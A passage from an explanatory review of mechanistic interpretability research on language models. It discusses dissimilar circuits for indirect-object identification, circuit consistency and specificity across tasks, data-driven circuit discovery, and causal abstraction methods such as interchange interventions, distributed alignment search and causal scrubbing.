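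If this inference is right, the subgraph solves the task with a head that makes the right answer less likely in the full GPT-2 small model. Repeating "Mary" in the prompt would test the inference. On such prompts, the subgraph should do no better than guessing, whereas the full model still ranked the right name higher on more than three quarters of them.

### Why does the complement fail?

Removing A lowers accuracy to 46.2 per cent, even though it leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place and B alone gets every answer right. If B were an independent mechanism at work in the model, removing A should do little harm. There are at least three possible explanations, which are this report's analysis and not findings by Chen and colleagues.

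One explanation is that subgraphs A and B both depend on the 96 edges they share, so removing A also removes those edges from B. The search found no accurate subgraph without the three-edge chain, so A and B probably both contain at least part of it. Removing only those three edges from the full model lowers accuracy to 31.2 per cent.

Another possible explanation is interference. When B runs alone, more than 31,000 other edges are inactive. In the complement of A, about 30,000 of them are active, and some may make the wrong name more likely. The 31.2 per cent accuracy suggests this, because a model that had merely lost information about the names would be right about half the time.

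The search may also be responsible. Its completeness term trains it to find a subgraph whose complement performs close to chance, so a complement score near 50 per cent shows that the training succeeded and is not independent evidence that A contains everything the model uses.

A researcher could remove the 1,062 edges that only A has and leave the 96 shared ones. If the model still answered correctly, the shared edges would account for the failure.

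The 100 per cent scores show less than they seem to, because each subgraph only has to put the right name ahead by any margin, and it does so while thousands of inputs that the model normally receives are set to zero. Chen and colleagues write that such subgraphs are normally active, unlike the backup heads that take over after an ablation. But they test each subgraph by running it alone or removing it, which shows what the subgraph can do but doesn't measure what it contributes to the intact model.

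Their own results with Edge Pruning, another learned-mask method, suggest that the loose target affects how much the circuits overlap. When indirect object circuits only had to favour the right answer, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4 per cent. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every token, a stricter test that fewer circuits can pass, the least similar pair overlapped by 34 per cent.

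### The argument from superposition

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model should have many circuits. They assume that each edge adds the same amount to the logits on a given prompt whichever other edges are present, so a subgraph's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. They connect this to superposition, because many contributions add up in a limited number of dimensions.

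Suppose $D$ numbers describe a subgraph's effect on all the prompts, and round each to a multiple of $\delta$. If there are more subgraphs than possible lists of rounded numbers, two subgraphs must have the same list. For subgraphs with $s$ of the model's $E$ edges, where no edge changes any number by more than $B$, this is certain if

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

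A stricter version of the condition ensures that two matching subgraphs share few edges. If the logit for the model's answer is also far enough above the others, a small difference in the logits won't change that answer.

The argument has a gap, because two subgraphs can match each other and both be wrong. The proof avoids this by assuming that a pruned model's logits stay close to the full model's, which is much of what has to be proved. The assumption that effects are additive is also doubtful for subgraphs that leave out 96 per cent of the edges.

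The proof also counts only one edge for each attention head or MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges. These have fewer than $2^{156}$ subsets, while the right-hand side of the condition is at least $2^D$. With one number per prompt, the condition therefore can't hold for 156 or more prompts. Matching subgraphs may still exist, but the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

### Many circuits that do the same thing

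*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares an author with Chen and colleagues' paper, also finds very different circuits for one task but attributes them to a single mechanism. In the main task, a model sees five words, a target word and ten other words, then the first five words again, and has to repeat the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

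In the largest model, circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. A researcher who looked only at the edges might conclude that rare and common words have partly separate circuits. Three further tests suggest otherwise:

- The edges that ACDC had selected for only one band got no answers right alone. Added to the edges common to all five conditions, they raised accuracy in the largest model by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others.
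- Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were almost enough to match the full circuits. In the four larger models, they closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the common edges and the full circuit.
- Circuits from separate runs on one band did equally well on each other's prompts, even when as few as 21 per cent of the edges appeared in all three runs.

Removing any one of the 75 circuits also left the model with almost no right answers, even though other circuits worked just as well. This is the same puzzle as with A and B, and here a shared core is a plausible explanation.

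In another test, the researchers replaced the model's state at the final word with its state on a prompt from a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because if the state already contained the answer, the output would follow the other prompt however the model had computed that answer.

A positive control makes the overall result more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components in six of them. The same tests detected two mechanisms in those six models. The tests can still miss differences between token positions or between features inside a component. Changing word frequency is also unlikely to make a model use another mechanism, so the result may not extend to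 other differences between circuits. Mahale, for example, found that indirect object circuits from different analysis choices were not interchangeable.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Two dissimilar subgraphs might be redundant mechanisms, both of which the model uses. They might be samples of one mechanism that share a core but differ in interchangeable edges. Or they might be artefacts of the search, which found ways of getting the right answer that the intact model doesn't use.

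Showing that a circuit is minimal doesn't rule out redundancy. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two nodes copy the same input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Each node alone makes a perfect and minimal circuit. Changing one node at a time reveals the full structure. When the input is 0, setting either node to 1 changes the output to 1, and only an explanation that includes both nodes predicts both results.

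Three experiments would help to separate the explanations for subgraphs such as A and B:

| Experiment | Redundant mechanisms | One mechanism, sampled differently | Artefact of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample only the shared edges in the intact model | The behaviour survives | The behaviour fails | No clear prediction |
| Resample every edge that belongs to only one of the two | The behaviour weakens or fails | The behaviour mostly survives | The behaviour mostly survives |
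| Repeat the search on a model with random weights | No accurate subgraph | No accurate subgraph | Accurate subgraphs appear |

Self-repair could preserve a behaviour in the first two experiments even if the edges normally matter. The third would detect only the most serious kind of artefact, in which the mask creates the ability by itself. A search could also combine parts that the model learned for other purposes, and the three-edge chain may be such a combination.

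For the copying task, the evidence favours one mechanism, from which ACDC picks different edges on each run. ACDC behaves similarly on indirect objects. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer, 174 edges appeared in every circuit, out of an average of 353 per circuit. A and B are harder to classify. The 11 recurring edges suggest a shared core, but removing any one edge of the three-edge chain from the full model breaks the chain and still leaves accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more. GPT-2 small can evidently do the task without the chain.

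## Does a circuit recur across examples and differ between tasks?

Subgraphs A and B were competing explanations of one task, but even a circuit with no competitor can reveal little about its task, because tests of necessity and sufficiency measure only average performance on that task. Suppose a model has an MLP block that prepares the token embeddings for all later computation. The block belongs in any circuit for addition because the model can't add without it, but it reveals little about addition in particular because the model also needs it to name a capital. Or suppose the model recalls small sums from memory and works out large ones digit by digit. A circuit containing the parts for both methods would pass the tests, although the model never uses all of it on a single example.

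In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore propose two further criteria. Consistency is the extent to which the same parts recur across examples of one task. Specificity is how much more performance on a task drops when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is ablated.

### The measures

Li and Subramani score every node on each example and keep the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task circuit $S_P$ contains the nodes that appear in at least a share $P$ of the $n$ example circuits. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers:

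$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If three examples have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}, and $P$ is 50 per cent, the task circuit is {a, b}. It covers two thirds of each of the first two circuits and one third of the last, so the average reuse is 56 per cent.

Let $\text{acc}_A(S)$ be the accuracy on task $A$ after ablating $S$, and let $R$ be a random set from outside the circuit, of the same size and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Necessity is the extra damage from ablating the circuit, as a share of normal accuracy:

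$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_A(R) - \text{acc}_A(S^A)}{\text{acc}_A(\varnothing)}$$

For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the researcher ablates task $B$'s circuit. With six tasks, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 57 points on average, the gap is 3 points.

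### Six tasks in five models

The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in the prompt, and easy and hard science questions. The five models had 2 to 4 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, Li and Subramani found circuits on 1,000 examples and measured zero ablations on 200 others. They used both EAP-IG and RelP, and took either whole components or MLP neurons as nodes. With $P$ at 50 per cent, the results were:

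| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits recur across examples, but ablating another task's circuit does almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits are specific to their task but hardly recur. Mean ablation gave the same pattern. The 5.4-point gap between own-task and other-task ablation comes from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points. The other three models had gaps close to zero.

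The size of the nodes explains much of the result for components. In Gemma-2-2B, each example's circuit has 24 of the model's 234 components. On a typical addition example, nearly all of the 24 components that EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of those. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so such circuits can differ little between tasks. Ablating so many blocks would probably ruin performance on any task, which would also bring the gap closer to zero.

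This also weakens the control. When a circuit contains most of the MLP blocks, too few remain outside it to form a random set with the same composition. The necessity of 0.47 for EAP-IG circuits in this model may therefore be too high. RelP's circuits leave enough MLP blocks for a proper match in the same model, and their necessity was only 0.11.

Reuse can be high even when the model can't do the task. Li and Subramani measured component circuits at ten points in the training of another model, OLMo-2-1B. Reuse was highest early in training and then declined, and accuracy on four of the six tasks stayed near chance for most of training.

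Low reuse of neurons is compatible with a small core of neurons that matters on most examples. In Gemma-2-2B, an example's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, whereas the task circuits found with EAP-IG average 2,242, under 1 per cent of the model's neurons. Yet ablating the neurons in these task circuits reduced accuracy more than ablating random neurons did, and the difference was 57 per cent of normal accuracy. Weak neurons may explain part of the low reuse, because the reuse measure counts a neuron that barely made the top 10 per cent as much as the most important one. But neurons were reused far less than components at every circuit size, so weak neurons don't explain all of it.

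### Learned features and the exceptions

Li and Subramani tested whether learned features combine the advantages of both kinds of node, using published SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. The features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, compared with at least 91 per cent for components on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of normal accuracy for features and 29.7 per cent for neurons. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller, which makes them easier to inspect. A larger dictionary did not make them more consistent.

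Li and Subramani compared component circuits for pairs of tasks and ablated only the components that one circuit had and the other lacked. For five of the six tasks, this harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. Addition was the exception, as ablating its exclusive components removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

The neuron circuit for indirect objects is an exception, because ablating it left accuracy unchanged. The feature circuits suggest why. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples did no harm, but ablating each example's own top 10 per cent cut the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison is uneven, since an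 example's top 10 per cent contains at least four times as many features as the shared set, but it does show that a circuit built only from what the examples have in common can leave out what matters on each one.

Necessity was near zero on Boolean logic with either kind of node, but most of the models did little better than chance even before ablation, so ablation could not lower their accuracy much.

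### Two methods, one task

Switching between EAP-IG and RelP also changed the circuit more than switching tasks did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56 when both came from EAP-IG, and about 0.38 when both came from RelP.

Some of this disagreement may come from the direction of patching. Li and Subramani used RelP to estimate the effect of copying original activations into the corrupted run, whereas EAP-IG averages gradients over points between the two prompts. Both results could be right, as with noising and denoising. But a researcher who used only one method could not tell how much of the circuit reflected the task and how much reflected the method.

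### Circuits that mix mechanisms

A high faithfulness score can also hide differences between examples. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this by mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which the prompt lists several objects and the box that holds each one, and the model must name the object in a given box. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept 5 per cent of the edges.

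| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does as well as the specialised ones, and its score does not reveal that it covers two tasks. Of its edges, 28 per cent appear in both specialised circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. Most other pairs of tasks gave similar results, although with EAP two of nine pairs did not.

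The failures across tasks may be compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that component circuits are not task-specific, because the tests differ. Li and Subramani removed whole components from the model, while Rai and colleagues kept a few edges and ablated the rest. Two tasks can use the same MLP blocks through different connections, much as subgraphs A and B shared many components but few edges. The component lists for two tasks may therefore match even if their edges differ.

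### Transfer between versions of a task

Rai and colleagues next asked whether one task can contain several mechanisms. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the length, the wording or the kind of names but not the rule for the answer. For each pair of variants, they ran each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts would explain. Over three models, this gave 136 pairs:

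| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 pairs, or 32 per cent, transferred both ways. Some failures were large. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to recall the last of eight objects, the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93, but the circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.27. In all three models, the indirect object circuit found on prompts with ordinary names failed on prompts with labels such as "Person X", and vice versa.

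The 86 one-way pairs are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms. One circuit may contain the other's mechanism and something more, as Rai and colleagues note, or one circuit may be poor. On prompts with three objects, Qwen's three-object circuit scored only 0.41, while its eight-object circuit scored 1.55. The test counts this as a successful transfer because it penalises only shortfalls, although 1.55 is further from the full model's score than 0.41 is from zero. On prompts with eight objects, the three-object circuit scored 0.44 and the eight-object circuit scored 1.06, so the pair counts as one-way. For addition, no transferred circuit fell more than about 3 points short, but two of the five pairs still count as one-way.

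The threshold also doesn't account for noise from the choice of prompts used to find a circuit, because Rai and colleagues resampled only the prompts used to test it. Circuits found from two halves of the same variant's prompts had a Jaccard index of only 0.58. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. A fairer comparison would measure how well a circuit from one half of a variant's prompts performs relative to a circuit from the other half.

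### Grouping the examples first

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples before averaging their attribution scores. In their version, DCD-Cluster, they:

1. Compute the attribution scores of all edges for each example.
2. Mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the example's total attribution.
3. Compress the resulting list of marked edges to 20 numbers.
4. Group examples with similar numbers using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
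5. Find a separate circuit for each group.

The algorithm sorted mixtures of different tasks into groups without seeing the task labels, and every group contained examples of only one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed both ways. But the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants in only four of the seven pairs, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two of the seven.

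For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups to the number of variants, because their automatic rule typically produced ten groups for only two or three variants. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which is appropriate because prompts with different wording may have different attribution scores even when the model handles them the same way.

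### Failed localisation, shared machinery or a varying circuit

The results for components could mean that the search failed to find where the model performs the task. The disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP supports this explanation, as does how easily whole MLP blocks fill a circuit. The explanation is less convincing for neuron circuits, because ablating them harms their own task more than other tasks.

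Another possibility is that the model uses the same mechanisms for different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for identifying indirect objects and for a task about coloured objects. The two circuits shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads and used largely the same process. This figure includes only heads, so the MLP blocks that dominate Li and Subramani's circuits can't explain the overlap.

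Li and Subramani object that circuits may share a part because every task needs it, in which case the overlap is not evidence of a shared algorithm. Their own example gives mixed evidence. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six task circuits found by EAP-IG share 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests it has no particular role in any task. Another attends strongly to digits in the addition task and to names in the indirect-object task, so it could be a general mechanism for retrieving relevant words. Ablating the heads that two related tasks share, and then testing an unrelated task as well, would help show whether those heads are general. If only the related tasks fail, the heads probably belong to a method specific to those two.

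Even then, the shared method may concern only the answer's format. Li and Subramani's RelP circuits overlapped most among the multiple-choice tasks, which share a format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises the same problem about its own comparison of two yes-or-no tasks, and warns against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting. It also cites Nainani and colleagues, who found that GPT-2's indirect object circuit survives changes to the prompt but gains extra input edges.

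Li and Subramani therefore ask whether researchers should define a circuit as a "fuzzy" subgraph that varies with the input. This fits the indirect object features, where the recurring part represents the template and the rest depends on the names. But if the definition allows any variation, no result could contradict it, because researchers could fit a new circuit to every prompt. A testable definition needs a rule that predicts which parts the model will use on a new prompt before anyone computes attribution scores for it. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new examples to their groups.

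## When does a circuit count as the model's algorithm?

An algorithm specifies the parts and connections of a circuit, as well as what value each part holds and how that value is computed from earlier ones. Researchers can therefore find the circuit without knowing the algorithm. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a search returns two attention heads and an MLP block. Even if the circuit is faithful, specific to addition and the same on every example, researchers would still not know whether the model adds the first two numbers and then the third, adds all three at once, or recalls a memorised answer.

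Wang and colleagues first found the attention heads for indirect objects and then worked out their roles. Other researchers begin with a proposed algorithm and look for it in the network, which Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where". The main framework for this strategy is causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network.

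### Swapping an intermediate sum

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds $x$, $y$ and $z$. One possible algorithm first computes $w = x + y$ and then outputs $w + z$. The researcher picks a place in the network that might hold $w$ and performs an interchange intervention, which runs the network on a base input but replaces the value at that place with its value from a source input. The researcher also makes the same swap in the algorithm, which gives an exact prediction to compare with the network's output.

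Let the base input be 1, 2, 3, with a sum of 6, and the source input 2, 4, 7, with a sum of 13. In the algorithm, the swap changes $w$ from 3 to 6 and leaves $z$ at 3, so the output should be 9. Other hypotheses about the same place predict other outputs:

| What the place holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| $x$ | 7 |
| $x + y$ | 9 |
| $y + z$ | 12 |
| $x + y + z$ | 13 |

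An output of 9 supports the proposed algorithm but doesn't prove it. Activations that hold $x$ and $y$ without having added them would also give 9. To check, the researcher can look for a smaller part of those activations that changes $x$ alone. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares hypotheses of this kind in GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In layers 1 to 4, swapping the separate numbers worked well, which suggests that the model had not yet added them.

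Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{w\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{w\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of input pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$. $N_{w\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output after the swap, $A_{w\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's, and the bracket equals 1 when they match. The choice of pairs matters because when $w$ has the same value in both inputs, the output should not change, so even a place that the network ignores will pass.

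### Distributed alignment search

A variable need not have any coordinates to itself. Distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger and colleagues' *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore looks for directions. The researcher freezes the network and learns a matrix $R$ whose columns are $k$ directions at right angles to one another, each of length 1. The intervention swaps only the part of the state that lies along them:

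$$h' = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

For example, suppose the adding network stores $w$ along the direction (1, 2) and $z$ along (2, −1), so that $h = w(1, 2) + z(2, -1)$, and later layers compute the answer as $(3h_1 + h_2)/5$. The base state is then (9, 3) and the source state is (20, 5).

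| What the researcher swaps | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (9, 3) | 6 |
| The first coordinate | (20, 3) | 12.6 |
| The second coordinate | (9, 5) | 6.4 |
| The part along (1, 2) | (12, 9) | 9 |

Neither coordinate holds $w$, but the direction does.

In the original method, the researcher has to choose $k$ by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns how many dimensions to use for a variable. The linear method is still in use. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to argue that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, by ordinary base-10 addition.

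DAS selects directions for their patching effect, and this kind of selection makes the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues most likely. Testing on new pairs can reveal overfitting, but a direction that works through a route the model doesn't normally use may also work on new pairs.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing in a 2022 article of that name. The researcher states which parts of the model matter and what each one computes, then swaps activations in ways that should leave the output unchanged if this hypothesis is right. The researcher can replace each activation with its value on any other input that gives the same result according to the hypothesis. Activations that supposedly don't matter can come from random inputs.

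When the adding network runs on the input 1, 2, 3, the activations for $w$ could be taken from a run on 2, 1, 9, because the first two numbers add up to 3 in both. The answer stays 6 if those activations hold only the sum, but becomes 7 if they hold $x$ alone. The researcher applies the same rule to the earlier parts that feed into $w$, so the test covers the whole proposed computation. A large loss of performance means the hypothesis left out something the network uses.

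### Learned features as variables

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues described earlier also has a track for locating an algorithm's variables. In two-digit addition, one such variable is whether to carry the one. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the swap should change the carry from 1 to 0 and the answer from 42 to 32.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons, and with SAE features. They trained a mask to select the coordinates or features that best matched the algorithm. As a baseline, they swapped the whole vector. The table shows the percentage interchange accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers.

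| Variable | DAS | Selected coordinates | Selected SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, object colours | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the right option, easy science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| A city's country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Whether to carry the one | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Across all such variables in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, features had a lower average score than coordinates in all 16 comparisons. At the best single layer, features scored higher in three, by one point each. A readable feature is therefore not necessarily a good match for a variable in an algorithm. DAS had an advantage because its directions were fitted to each variable, whereas the SAEs learned their features without information about the task. Like the earlier comparisons on the residual stream, this one provides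 little evidence about MLP neurons.

Swapping the whole vector can succeed without isolating anything. In the multiple-choice tasks, it scored 100 per cent at its best layer for the letter of the right answer. It did worse on average because the vector often holds the letter and the position together, so the swap changes both.

No method found a convincing carry variable. On this benchmark, a swap that never changed the output would score 25 per cent. Mueller and colleagues describe the results for Gemma as chance and those for Llama as faint signs of success. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store one in a form that linear methods miss. The first explanation is plausible, since Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit and the size of the sum by separate routes.

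The results for indirect objects were better. Mueller and colleagues found that, of the four S-inhibition heads, three were the best fit for the position of the repeated name and the fourth was the best fit for the name itself. Directions inside the heads matched the predicted logit differences more closely than whole heads did, with a squared error of 2.20 instead of 2.45 for position and 2.08 instead of 2.82 for the name. Here the researchers had first located a circuit and could then say more precisely what its parts compute.

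Entrants in a later competition on the same benchmark tried more flexible methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that two nonlinear extensions of DAS raised the average score for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 per cent. Only one of the extensions has a result for the carry variable, and it scored 53 per cent, no better than DAS. The organisers ask for more controls, because a flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

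### If the map can be anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, turn this worry into a theorem. Causal abstraction requires a reversible map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, but its definition does not require the map to be linear. They prove that, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

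- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- One can divide the network's neurons into groups that follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why this works. In the adding network, the input 1, 2, 3 has its own state, so a flexible enough map can assign $w = 3$ to that state. It could equally assign $x + z = 4$, for an algorithm that starts by adding the first and third numbers. After the swap, the reverse map turns the edited variables into a network state. Every output has a state that produces it, so the map can return one that produces the predicted answer. The map then does the arithmetic, and the network only converts the resulting state into an output.

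Sutter and colleagues accept that the theorem's assumptions can fail. For example, some models with large vocabularies may not be able to produce certain outputs. The theorem also shows only that a suitable map exists, which they compare to extreme overfitting. They therefore tested whether training could find such a map.

One experiment used Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm for identifying indirect objects. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, which determines the answer. A nonlinear map reached perfect interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only when the model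 was fully trained.

In another experiment, a small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to output "true" if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm starts by checking whether each pair is equal. Its accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps, so a researcher could locate the computation only with the linear maps. However, accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first vector stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small to fit this algorithm, so in practice training doesn't fit every algorithm easily.

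The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that the model represents each variable along a set of directions. Sutter and colleagues point out this assumption and cite evidence that some concepts aren't represented that way. If the assumption is false for a variable, a low score may mean only that the method tested for the wrong kind of representation.

Linear maps are still preferable in one respect, because attention heads and MLP blocks read the residual stream through weight matrices, so a later part of the model can pick up a direction in a single step. A value that only an eight-layer map can recover may be present without being usable in a single step. Some variables may not be linear, since several layers together could decode a more complex form, but a linear match is better evidence of what the model uses.

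Controls can also make a high score more convincing. Repeating the search on random weights would have shown that the perfect maps for indirect objects were unreliable evidence of the model's algorithm. Testing on new names would have shown this too, because Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy was low when the training and test sentences shared no names. Linear maps also need these controls, since they were sometimes more accurate than the model and so may have learned part of the task.

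### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, so each variant should keep the algorithm. They then count how often a model's internal states are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, measuring similarity by how well a linear map can turn one set of states into the other. The score is 1 if a model is closer to its own variant only half the time, because the two models are then indistinguishable, and 0 if it is always closer to its own variant.

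The first test used 600 small transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The set contained 100 versions of each of six algorithms written for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting. Versions of the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and sorting algorithms compared with counting algorithms scored 0.01.

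On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The result is weaker evidence than the test with known algorithms, because models in one family also share training data and design, which could make their states similar for other reasons. The method also requires a circuit to start from, since the researcher must know which parts are safe to alter.

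### What kind of claim does each method support?

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about models by the type of evidence they need. They use the three rungs of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation and illustrate them with a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Probes and texts that activate a feature | Refusal is decodable from this layer |
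| Intervention | Does changing them change refusal? | Ablation, patching and steering | Changing them affects refusal on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | Would a given change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | A model of the causes that states what stays fixed | The change would have caused refusal in this run |

Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. A probe that predicts refusal may be detecting an earlier concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Steering the model towards refusal shows that a direction can control refusal, but not that the model normally uses that direction to decide whether to refuse.

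Joshi and colleagues also distinguish relying on evidence from the wrong rung of the causal ladder from failing to show that an explanation is unique. Ablating a circuit supports the claim that it affects the behaviour, but calling it *the* circuit requires ruling out alternatives, such as the dissimilar subgraphs found for indirect-object identification.

Their third rung is harder to apply to language models than it appears from the table. Researchers can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and directly observe what would have happened, whereas doctors can't rerun a patient's treatment. It is much harder to say what would have happened if the model had represented the text as being about France, because that depends on which activations represent France. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching amounts to a true counterfactual. They hold that DAS falls short because it checks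 predictions across pairs of inputs. Causal scrubbing also replaces activations with values from other inputs, yet their coding scheme lists it as counterfactual.

They also checked the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers. About 53 per cent used language that could imply more than the method supports, such as "encodes" for the result of a probe. In papers on circuit discovery, the average share was 64 per cent. Language models coded the claims, with only moderate agreement, and people oversaw a check of 12 papers against the originals. The overall share falls to 47 per cent if conventional verbs and phrases like "the circuit" count as harmless. The study measures how readers might take the wording, so it isn't evidence that the experiments are wrong.

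### Levels and mechanisms

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system: the problem it solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that implement them. A circuit in a language model belongs to the third level. Causal abstraction is a way to connect it to the second, the level of the algorithm.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher of science Carl Craver argues that for a part to belong to a mechanism, changing the part should change the behaviour, and producing the behaviour should also change the part. The constant unit C in the OR network meets only the first requirement, as do the neurons that Yavuz found for capital cities, at least across the questions in that study.

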